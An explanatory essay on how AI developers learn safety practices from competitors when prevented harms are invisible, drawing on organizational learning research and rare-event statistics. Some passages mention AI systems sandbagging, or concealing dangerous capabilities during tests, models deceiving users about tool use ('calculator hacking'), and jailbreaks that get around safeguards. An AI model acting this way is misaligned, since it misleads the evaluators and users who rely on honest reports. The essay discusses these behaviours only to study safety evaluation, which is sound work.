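# How AI developers learn safety practices from each other when the payoffs are invisible

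## What it takes to learn a safety practice from a competitor

AI developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train AI models, learn safety practices from one another. A safety practice is anything a company does repeatedly to prevent harm, such as testing a model for dangerous knowledge before release or monitoring the automated agents that run on it. Deployers, the organizations that use a developer's model in their own work or products, also copy practices. Scholars of organizations use the term vicarious learning when an organization learns from what others do and what happens to them. Park and Puranam (2020), in *Learning what they think vs. learning what they do*, trace the theory to the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on social learning among children.

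Instead of learning from competitors, a developer could learn from its own accidents, as older industries often did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that this may not work for AI, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global and would leave no second attempt. Copying other organizations' practices seems to avoid this problem, and it has a history in safety work. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes industries that built programs to spot the warning signs of accidents because they had so few accidents of their own to study. Others imitated those programs, and the report gives medicine's Patient Safety Reporting System as an example. An imitator doesn't have to invent a practice, but it still needs some reason to think the practice works.

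### The learning loop

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review that much later work builds on, describe organizations as turning lessons from the past into routines, meaning the rules, procedures and conventions that guide what their members do. When the past in question is a competitor's, the process has five steps:

1. A company adopts a practice.
2. Something happens, or nothing does.
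3. Other companies observe the practice, and perhaps the result.
4. They infer a link between the two.
5. They copy the practice or ignore it.

Each copier is then one more company for the rest to watch, and the loop starts again.

A case from Anthropic (2026) fits these steps well. In May 2025 the company activated safeguards meant mainly to stop people of modest means and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and block dangerous content. Some other companies then adopted similar classifiers. In its review of the policy behind the safeguards, Anthropic lists this adoption as a success, along with the classifiers' growing accuracy and the discovery that a company could run them at reasonable cost. None of these measures how many attacks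 were prevented, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them, since would-be attackers who give up rarely say so. Competitors could learn from Anthropic that the practice was feasible and affordable, but much less about whether it was necessary or sufficient.

### Why the payoff matters

The payoff of a safety practice is the harm it prevents minus its drawbacks. The drawbacks are usually easy to see: engineers' time, slower answers, and customers annoyed by a refusal. But nobody can observe the harm prevented, because it depends on what would have happened if the company hadn't used the practice.

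Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. On average it prevents $5 million of harm a year, for a net payoff of $4 million. But in nearly every year, neither a company with the safeguard nor one without it will have an accident. The only difference an outsider can see is the $1 million expense, which counts against the safeguard.

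Park and Puranam's model shows exactly where the missing payoff does its damage. They imagine two managers who hire for separate divisions of one company and do not know at first which type of candidate is best. Each manager holds a belief about the value of every type. When one of them sees the other hire a certain type, and sees how well the hire performs, the observer revises the belief about that type by a simple rule:

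new belief = old belief + φ × (observed payoff − old belief)

Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the observer learns. With φ at 0.25, an observer who valued a type at 0.5 and sees a payoff of 0.9 raises that value to 0.6. The rule changes the value only in response to an observed payoff, so an observer who sees the hire but never learns how it turned out keeps the old value.

Park and Puranam find that watching helps even when only the action is visible, as long as the learner can infer what they can't see. A colleague who keeps hiring the same type of person, for example, presumably has a reason. That inference is much weaker for safety practices, because the company being watched may know as little about the payoff as its observers do. It may keep a practice for years because nobody has found a reason to stop.

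The managers can also skip the observing and tell each other what they think. Park and Puranam represent this as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − φ) × own belief + φ × the other's belief

This rule does not include payoffs. Suppose one developer's safety team values a practice at 0.8, another's values it at 0.2, both adjust at once, and φ is again 0.25. Their estimates move to 0.65 and 0.35 after one conversation, to 0.575 and 0.425 after two, and settle on 0.5 with more talk. They would settle there whether the true value were 0.9 or zero. In the full model, the managers' own results keep correcting their beliefs toward the truth. A developer that cannot see its own results lacks that correction, so conversation alone can produce agreement without making anyone better informed.

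The same model shows how a false belief can persist. A manager who wrongly thinks a type of candidate is poor never hires one and so never finds out. Watching someone else try the neglected option can correct the belief. Sharing beliefs does this less well, because people who think alike try the same things. Park and Puranam find that observation works better when there are few options, when the options differ widely in value and when there is no time pressure. AI developers are under heavy time pressure, which favors sharing beliefs. But the comparison may not apply to them at all, because the managers in the model get a noisy result after every choice, and a developer guarding against catastrophe does not.

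### Two things an observer may not know

Causal ambiguity means not knowing which action produced an outcome. According to *Causal ambiguity* (Reed and DeFillippi, 2014), the economists Lippman and Rumelt introduced the idea in 1982 to explain why competitors fail to copy a successful firm. A firm's skills may be hard to put into words, or its practices may work only in combination, so outsiders can see that the firm succeeds but not why.

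A company can copy a practice without knowing which parts of it work, as Intel does when it builds chip factories. *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) describes how Intel's managers, unsure what gives their plants such high yields of working chips, reproduce everything in a new plant, down to the color of the walls and the size of the screws. The method is wasteful, but it makes sense because Intel can measure the yield and so knows that something it is copying works.

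Outcome ambiguity means not knowing whether an outcome was good or bad. Zollo treats it as the more basic problem because it arises before any question of causes. In corporate acquisitions, which he studies, managers often cannot tell how well their past deals went, so they may judge their skill by how many deals they have done. This is one way superstitious learning arises, in which people believe they have learned something but are wrong about the link between action and outcome.

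A developer that wants to prevent AI-assisted weapons work faces both ambiguities. It may filter its training data, train the model to refuse, run classifiers and ban suspicious accounts. If no attack follows, nobody knows which of the four measures was responsible, or whether they have succeeded at all, because an attack may still be in preparation. A competitor could copy all four together, as Intel copies a factory's methods, but it would have no equivalent of a factory's measured yield to show that they work.

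### Rare, late and unnoticed failures

Payoffs become invisible in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

The failure that a safety practice is meant to prevent may be rare. Developers must always guard against a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help, for example, but their safeguards can go for years without a real trial. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, examined how organizations interpret history when there are so few events to learn from, and concluded that the methods in use do not reliably lead to valid knowledge. Even after a disaster, Levitt and March point out, disputes over responsibility and legal liability get in the way of working out what happened.

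Evidence that a safety practice works may come late. Months can pass between a conversation with a model and any harm that follows from it, and formal studies are slow too. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial because quick tests could no longer determine how much biological risk its models posed. The results were still ambiguous, and the company says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A competitor that waited for the results would therefore be learning about a model that had already been surpassed.

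A safety practice may also fail without anyone noticing. Stelling and colleagues mention sandbagging, in which an AI system conceals a dangerous capability during testing. The developer publishes the passing result, competitors read it, and the testing practice looks sound to all of them.

Watching companies for longer helps reveal failures that appear late, and watching more companies helps reveal rare ones. Neither helps much with failures that nobody detects. Someone has to look harder to find those, although the incident disclosures of 2026 did reveal some of them.

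### Three modes of imitation

Companies copy each other whether or not they can see results. In 1997 Pamela Haunschild of Stanford and Anne Miner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison distinguished three kinds of imitation. In frequency imitation, a company does what many others do. In trait imitation, it copies companies with some attractive feature, typically size, prestige or general success. In outcome imitation, the only kind that requires someone to have seen results, it copies a practice that seems to have worked for others. An AI developer might adopt a pre-release test because most of its rivals run one, because OpenAI runs one, or because the test caught something dangerous elsewhere.

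Haunschild and Miner tested the distinction by studying how companies chose investment banks for 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. They measured outcomes by the premium, the amount a buyer pays above the target's market value. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997), companies learned from other buyers' results and favored banks associated with low premiums, but only when the results were extremely clear. Banks with a record of high premiums still won some business, which Haunschild attributed to their being well known and successful. When a deal was hard to judge, for instance because nobody could say what the target was worth, companies gave less weight to premiums and more to the number of other firms using a bank.

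The finding is discouraging for AI safety. A premium is a dollar figure attached to a particular deal and known soon after it. If buyers learned from premiums only in extreme cases, AI developers are unlikely to learn much from harms that did not occur. Acquisitions in the 1980s and 1990s differ greatly from AI development, and a developer with a large research staff may weigh evidence more carefully than a company choosing a bank. Still, one would expect firms in any industry to rely more on how many others have adopted a practice, and on the reputation of those adopters, when its outcomes are hard to see.

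The number of adopters can still be informative if the earlier ones had evidence of their own. *Vicarious Learning and Inferential Accuracy in Adoption Processes* (Terlaak and Gong, 2008) develops a theory of how a firm can judge a practice from which firms adopt, decline, keep or abandon it. Abandonment should be especially informative, since a company that drops a practice has at least tried it, but in AI it is hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their published commitments over time without a clear justification, and outsiders could not easily tell whether those companies had learned something or merely lowered their standards.

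### How developers see each other's practices

Some developers want competitors to copy them. Levitt and March observe that firms lose when others copy their technical secrets, but often gain when others copy practices that confer legitimacy, such as accounting conventions that make every firm using them look respectable. Safety practices share features of both. Anthropic says it published its policy in 2023 partly because it hoped other companies would introduce similar ones. Because it wants to be copied, other developers can observe its practices more easily.

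The most public channel is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework states intentions, and Stelling and colleagues caution that documented commitments may not match what a company does.

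Reports released with new models show more of what developers actually do. METR notes that for its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much access to the model helped novices, tested the model on work toward acquiring pathogens, and ran a public biology benchmark. A competitor can adopt a list of tests like this almost unchanged. Research papers describe methods in more detail, sometimes enough for a competitor to reproduce the technique. Employees who change companies can bring knowledge that no document contains, including which practices their old company tried and quietly dropped, though confidentiality agreements limit what they may share.

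The last channel is the industry body. Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, listed on the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page: weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak is a valuable partial outcome because it shows that a particular safeguard failed, but it does not show how often anyone has used it to do harm. The exchange is confidential, so developers outside the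 Forum do not see it, although the Forum plans to try sharing with some of them.

A developer can find plenty to copy through these channels. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and a company that adopted the best commitment from each of its peers would have scored 54 percent. But the scores measure only written commitments, so a developer at the median could triple its score by copying its peers and still not know whether it had prevented any harm. Outcome imitation is the only mode that checks a practice against its results, and it has so little evidence to use that it is unclear whether imitation can find the practices that work.

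## How little a record without accidents proves

When accidents are rare, a company's clean record is weak evidence that its safety practices work, even though developers looking for a practice to copy will naturally start with companies that have had no accidents. Simple probability shows how weak this evidence is.

Suppose each company uses one of two safety practices. Under practice A, the chance of a serious failure in any month is 0.01, or about one failure every eight years. Under practice B, it is 0.001, or about one every 83 years. Nobody knows which practice has which rate. A competitor watches one company for 24 months and sees no failure.

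If p is the monthly chance of failure and the months are independent, the chance of getting through n months without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Over two years, that is 0.99^24, or 0.79, under A and 0.999^24, or 0.98, under B. A company with the worse practice will therefore get through two years without a failure almost four times out of five.

The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favors B over A, is 0.98 divided by 0.79, or 1.24. A ratio of 1 would favor neither. By Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Someone who thought the company equally likely to be using A or B should now put the chance of B at 55 percent. A skeptic who started at 10 percent should move to 12, and an enthusiast at 90 percent should move to 92. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a review of how people learn from unusual events, lists reliance on prior beliefs among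 the typical reactions. Even a perfect reasoner would rely mostly on prior beliefs when the evidence is this weak, so two developers who disagree about a practice can see two years pass without an accident and still disagree.

A single failure would give them much stronger evidence. If the company had exactly one in the 24 months, the likelihood ratio would be about 8 in favor of A. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same comparison for a safety test of 520 prompts and finds that which result is stronger evidence depends on how common the harm is. When testers are trying to distinguish a harmful-answer rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent, a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the rates are 1 in 100,000 and half that, one harmful answer carries about 266 times as much evidence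 as a clean test. A clean record is useful evidence only if failures would probably have shown up in it.

### The rule of three

One can also ask how bad a practice could be and still plausibly leave a clean record. The usual convention is to find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Kaur traces the formal result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about an operation with no reported complications. They recommended it for samples of more than 30.

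For 24 clean months, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 12 percent a month, so the record is compatible with a practice more than ten times worse than A. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 299 clean trials to bring the bound below 1 percent and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1 percent. If each month counts as one trial, it would take about 25 years to rule out a practice as bad as A and about 250 years to confirm one as good as B.

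The bound means only that a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, not that the true rate is 95 percent likely to be lower. A probability for the rate itself requires a prior belief, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express no opinion can give conflicting estimates. After 24 clean months, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an estimate of 3.8 percent a month, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 2 percent. The paper recommends basing the prior on real knowledge and cautions that a deliberately conservative bound can distort later calculations. For example, a developer that used the 12 percent bound as its expected failure rate could greatly overestimate the value of a safeguard.

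### Adding up several companies' records

If five companies use the same practice and none has a failure in 24 months, the observer has 120 company-months without a failure. The chance of that is 0.30 under A and 0.89 under B, a likelihood ratio of about 3. An observer who began at even odds would now be 75 percent confident in B. Reaching a ratio of 20, which many people would find convincing, takes 331 company-months without a failure, or about five and a half years of watching all five companies.

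Adding up the months supports learning from others only if three assumptions hold. First, the companies must be using the same practice, and two developers that both report "pre-release testing" may do very different things. Second, their failures must be independent. If all five rely on the same vendor's filter, one flaw could affect them all, and in the extreme case the 120 months provide no more evidence than 24. Third, the systems must be similar enough that a month without an accident at one company is evidence about the others.

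The same requirement applies to a single company over time, and AI developers replace their models every few months. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, across four OpenAI deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Rates also changed a good deal while a single model was in use, partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the model.

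An observer might therefore count only the months since each company's latest release. With three months for each of five companies, the likelihood ratio is 1.15, lower than for one company whose system stayed the same for two years. This count is probably too strict, since successive models have a lot in common, but nobody knows how much to discount the older months. The discount matters most for new capabilities, which the older models did not have.

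### Failures that nobody notices

Now suppose that people notice only one in ten failures, instead of all of them. The chance of a noticed failure is then the detection rate times the true failure rate, or 0.001 a month under A and 0.0001 under B. The table shows how this affects the likelihood ratio.

| Clean months in total | Ratio if people notice every failure | Ratio if they notice one in ten |
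|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| 120 | 2.96 | 1.11 |
| 240 | 8.8 | 1.24 |
| 600 | 228 | 1.7 |

Ten years of accident-free records from all five companies (600 months) would settle the question if people noticed every failure. If people notice only one failure in ten, those records provide little evidence, less than one company's record did with perfect detection.

A noticed failure is still useful evidence. One in 24 months is almost 10 times as likely under A as under B, provided that detection is equally poor under both practices. If detection differs, that ratio no longer holds. A company that uses A and notices one failure in ten will report failures just as often as a company that uses B and notices them all. Anyone comparing their incident counts would rate the two practices equal, and if the first company monitored its systems any less, its practice would look better.

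Medicine has long dealt with this problem. When a treatment is reported to have had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining studies of side effects, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99 percent of residents report having had no burglaries. Burglary is probably rare there, but the same report from only 10 percent would be much weaker evidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is, because too many cases go unreported. It recommends instead applying the rule of three to patients in trials, who were at least being examined, though this method can overstate the risk.

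### Failures that have not surfaced yet

A failure may also take time to become visible. Suppose it always takes 12 months, as it might if someone used a model's advice in a long project. After 24 months, the observer can see failures only from the first 12, and the likelihood ratio for one company drops from 1.24 to 1.11. If the company adopted the practice six months ago, its record shows no failures, however bad the practice is.

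Statisticians call such data censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event had time to appear. A recent month without a visible failure should be recorded as "not yet" rather than "no failure." When delays vary, one can give each month partial credit. If F(t) is the share of failures that surface within t months, a month t months in the past has a p × F(t) chance of having produced a visible failure by now. The credit is therefore close to zero for recent months and rises to nearly full for older ones.

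Developers who ignore this correction and copy the practice with the cleanest record will tend to pick a recent one, and many practices in AI are recent. If two practices are both as bad as A, but one has been in use for 24 months and the other for six, then with a 12-month delay the older one has an 11 percent chance of a visible failure by now and the newer one has none.

Delay also makes it harder to work out what caused a failure. Lomi, Larsen and Ginsberg (1997), in *Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, studied this with computer simulations of the Beer Game, a management exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order beer from one another. Customer demand rises once, from four cases a week to eight, and stays there. But orders take two weeks to arrive and deliveries take two more, and most players, including top managers, find it almost impossible to keep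 costs down. The simulations contain no random noise that longer experience could average out. Each player reacts to the effects of decisions that the others have since changed. AI developers are in a similar position when a failure surfaces after they and their competitors have changed their models and safeguards, though Beer Game players can at least see their costs every week.

### Why more data cannot replace assumptions

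The example also simplified the problem by assuming the observer knew that the failure rate was either 0.01 or 0.001. A real developer also has to worry about kinds of failure that nobody has seen. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all outcomes that don't appear in the data.

The classic way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new is the Good–Turing estimator. It takes the share of observations that occurred exactly once, because outcomes seen once are the closest thing to outcomes not seen at all. If an AI agent completes 1,000 runs and 30 kinds of failure each appear once, the estimated chance that the next run brings something new is 3 percent. The method is useless for a clean record. If "nothing happened" appears 24 times and there are no other outcomes, no outcome has occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero.

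Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no other method can solve the problem in general. Their theorem concerns relative error, which depends on the ratio of the estimate to the truth. If the true monthly chance of a $1 billion accident is 0.00001 and a developer estimates 0.001, the absolute error is tiny. But the developer expects to lose $1 million a month instead of $10,000, so it will misjudge the payoff of every safeguard.

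A simple case adapted from their paper shows the difficulty. In one world, the monthly chance of an unseen catastrophe is 1 in 14,400, and in another it is 1 in 1.44 million. In both worlds, the chance of going 120 months without a catastrophe is more than 99 percent. If none occurs, the data are the same in both, so any method must give the same estimate, and that estimate will be wrong by a factor of ten or more in at least one of the worlds.

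Even a very long record is not guaranteed to separate these two worlds, because the theorem shows that every estimation method has some fixed distribution on which it keeps failing at larger and larger sample sizes. To prove it, Mossel and Ohannessian start with outcomes that each have half the probability of the one before. Further along the sequence, they split each portion of probability between two outcomes, giving one a quarter and the other three quarters, and leave open which gets which. At each of a series of growing sample sizes, there is a small but fixed chance that the data look identical under both arrangements, although the missing masses differ by a ratio of 7 to 5, so the method must fail on one of them. Choosing that arrangement at every step produces a single distribution on which the method keeps failing as the sample grows.

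The errors that the proof guarantees are very small, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to make them larger. In practice, any useful estimate of unseen risks must rest on an assumption about the distribution, and some assumptions do work. If the distribution has a heavy tail, so that rare outcomes of new kinds keep turning up, one can learn the missing mass with the Good–Turing method. If each outcome is less likely than the last by a constant factor, one can estimate that factor from common outcomes and extrapolate. For AI safety, everyday failures can therefore help predict catastrophes only if both follow the same pattern, which the everyday failures alone cannot establish.

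Developers can still put an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure, because the bound only has to be at least as high as the true chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a bound that a developer can check after every test without invalidating the guarantee. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 percent. The method also works when an AI model labels most of the sessions, as long as every real failure has some chance of being properly checked. But it treats all failures alike, and Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on expected harm if an event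 too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Forecasting rare behavior in AI models

A tester can ask an AI model the same question 10,000 times, whereas nobody can rerun a company's last two years. Several groups have used repeated questioning to estimate how often models do things that almost never appear in ordinary tests.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of prompts to try to predict how a model would behave across a much larger number. For each prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, so they studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumed that the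 top scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extended it to larger samples they had not tested.

The straight line is the kind of assumption that the theorem requires. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives it some support, and it did fairly well in practice. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. Coming within a factor of ten is a good result for such rare events, but practices A and B differ by only that much.

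The method was tested only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, whereas models answer billions of prompts a day. The small and large samples also came from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so the prompts that matter most may look nothing like the sample.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer per request. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests when they took one answer to each, and at least one harmful reply to 74 percent when they took 10,000.

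Since so many repetitions take a lot of computing, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version of it, collected harmful answers from that version, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts for one thousandth. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when the next person words the same request differently.

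The method requires access to the model's internals, which competitors do not have for most leading models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) worked only from models' answers. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates are for prompts drawn from a distribution they constructed, so they allow comparisons between models but do not show how often real users would trigger the behavior.

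A less reliable assumption is that parts of a model's internal activity are independent when they are merely uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, finds that a technique based on this assumption mainly overestimates rare events. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that freshly trained models often produce undesirable outputs, and that later training makes those outputs improbable. As that training improves, developers need more data to measure how often the remaining undesirable outputs occur.

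Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared their forecasts of a new model's misbehavior with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method got the direction right 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers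 may be able to fix.

Better engineering will not reveal failures too rare to appear in the sample. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million, by the same formula used for practice A's clean record. If the failure depends on a tool that earlier models lacked, old conversations may never trigger it.

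Outsiders can repeat part of this work. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. So a competitor could learn roughly how often another developer's model misbehaves in common ways. To learn the payoff of a safety practice, it would also need to know how often misbehavior leads to harm, which depends on what people do after the conversation ends.

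## How success teaches the wrong lesson

A few years without an accident are weak evidence that a company's safety methods work, but people seldom treat them so cautiously. The company's staff become more confident in its methods, though they may be misreading their own record. Competitors want to learn those methods, but they may be choosing whom to copy from a group that leaves out the companies that failed.

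### Superstitious learning

Superstitious learning means being wrongly convinced that one has learned what works. The idea goes back to an experiment that the psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. As Zollo recounts it, Skinner's pigeons received food at regular intervals regardless of what they did. They began to repeat whatever they happened to be doing when the first food arrived, such as walking in circles or pecking at one part of the cage. A later experiment with people partly confirmed the result. Zollo suggests that the effect was weaker in people because they had less at stake than the pigeons, which had lost a quarter of their body weight.

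According to Levitt and March, organizations fall into the same error when their success hardly depends on what they do. In very good times, or when targets are low, almost any routine works, so managers keep the ones they happened to start with. In very bad times no routine works, so managers keep switching. In both cases, they feel that they are learning from results.

A company trying to prevent a rare accident sees good results nearly all the time. Suppose a developer tests its first model for two weeks before release and nothing goes wrong. After five more releases without an accident, two weeks may have become the company's standard, and its staff may believe that experience supports it. But the company would probably have had the same record with one week of testing, and might have had it with none.

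Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, made a similar point about nuclear power. Most people who work in nuclear safety never experience a major accident, so they are likely to overestimate their ability to prevent one. Most scientists, by contrast, probably underestimate their chances of making a major discovery because such discoveries are so rare. Levinthal and March reached both conclusions by reasoning and did not test them on engineers or scientists.

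They also argued that promotion makes overconfidence worse. Results depend on both ability and luck, and companies promote the people with the best results. Those people have, on average, had better luck than they can expect in future, so senior managers tend to underestimate the risks they take. At an AI developer, promotion based on results could favor a manager who cut a safety test short, released the model on time and saw no harm follow.

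Companies have some protection against this. Levitt and March note that an organization usually includes people who opposed a decision and feel no need to defend it, and that new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. A safety team that argued unsuccessfully for a longer test might be one such critic, but without a visible failure it would have little evidence that the decision was wrong.

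### When confidence grows faster than competence

Zollo's contribution was to separate two things that grow with experience. Competence, in Zollo's sense, is an understanding of which actions cause which results. Confidence is the belief that one has this understanding. A company falls into a "confidence trap" when

d(confidence)/d(experience) > d(competence)/d(experience)

that is, when each additional piece of experience raises confidence more than competence. Intel, with its exact copies of factories it does not fully understand, is Zollo's example of the reverse, which he calls humble learning.

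Managers are more likely to fall into the trap when outcomes are ambiguous, because they are tempted to treat experience as proof of skill. Zollo gives the example of Banc One, an American bank with long experience of moving newly bought banks onto its computer systems. It applied its usual routines to a Colorado bank that was already changing systems, and trying to do both at once led to a long period of instability. Zollo considers overconfidence one explanation.

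A calculation shows how wide the gap can become. Suppose each of a developer's releases has a 30 percent chance of causing some harm, and people notice one such case in ten. The chance that a release looks clean is then 97 percent, and the chance that ten in a row look clean is 0.97^10, or 74 percent. A manager who starts with no opinion and counts every clean-looking release as a success could estimate the chance that the next one will be harmless with Laplace's rule of succession:

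(successes + 1) / (trials + 2) = 11/12, or 92 percent

After one release the estimate would have been 67 percent. The true figure was 70 percent throughout, and the manager could not have learned from the ten releases how to raise it.

### Evidence from bank acquisitions

Zollo looked for confidence traps among American banks, which bought one another in large numbers between 1985 and 1995. He interviewed 45 decision-makers at 12 banks, then sent a survey to the 250 largest bank holding companies in 1996. The final analysis covered 167 acquisitions by 29 banks.

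One manager at each bank rated its acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great." Zollo compared these ratings with the buyer's stock return over the 36 months after each deal, relative to companies of similar size and similar market value for their assets. If managers could tell which deals had gone well, the deals they rated higher should have had higher returns. The correlation between ratings and returns was 0.063, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

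Zollo then calculated, for each acquisition, what share of the bank's earlier deals its manager considered successful. The higher that share, the worse the next acquisition tended to turn out. Perceived success may have made banks careless, but Zollo saw two other possible explanations. Banks that were unhappy with their past deals may have worked harder to improve. The pattern may also reflect regression to the mean, which *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* (Denrell, Fang and Liu, 2015) describes as the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more average ones. A bank that had been lucky would tend to do worse the next time because luck does not carry over.

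To address these objections, Zollo also tested whether the harmful effect of perceived success grew as banks made more acquisitions, and found that it did. Regression to the mean would, if anything, make the effect shrink, since luck tends to average out over a longer record. The test is weaker evidence against the other explanation, because a bank with many disappointing deals also had more mistakes to learn from.

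The table shows the size of the effects, calculated from Zollo's coefficients. It compares banks whose managers rated an average share of past deals as successful with banks where that share was one standard deviation, or about 38 percentage points, higher. In the last three rows, the bank is one standard deviation above average on the named feature and average on the others.

| Type of bank | Effect of higher perceived success on the next deal's three-year return |
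|---|---|
| Average bank | −14 percentage points |
| More experience (about ten more acquisitions) | −32 |
| More written tools (about four more) | +5 |
| More varied acquisitions | 0 |

The written tools were manuals, checklists and planning models for handling acquisitions. Zollo argues that writing them forces managers to spell out their beliefs about cause and effect, and to share mistakes that others would not otherwise hear about. Zollo also expected written reviews of past deals to help, but the measure did not include them. A bank's experience was varied if it had bought both profitable and unprofitable targets, which made it harder to assume that the next deal would be like the last. Experience alone did not clearly improve results.

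The study has several weaknesses. Only 51 of 164 eligible banks answered the survey, and they were larger than average. Managers rated their own companies' deals in 1996, sometimes years afterward, so the ratings may not match how confident they felt when they made the next acquisition. The near-zero correlation shows that managers and the stock market disagreed about which deals had gone well, but the market was not necessarily right, because a stock price also reflects everything else that happens to a bank. And when a bank made several acquisitions within three years, their returns overlapped, so the 167 deals provide fewer than 167 independent observations.

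The abstract of the published version, *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, presents the problem as especially relevant to rare and complex decisions, because their results are hard to judge. AI safety decisions fit that description. The remedy may not carry over as well. AI developers already write a great deal about their safety methods, but they cannot record a failure that nobody noticed. Zollo accepts that writing things down can also raise confidence, but expects sharing errors and poor results to keep that confidence in check. A safety manual that records only procedures could therefore raise developers' confidence without improving their competence.

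### The missing failures

A company that judges its own record realistically can still learn the wrong lesson from others. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, pointed out that the organizations visible at any time have survived a process that eliminated many others. Risky practices can look good among the survivors even if they made no difference to performance overall.

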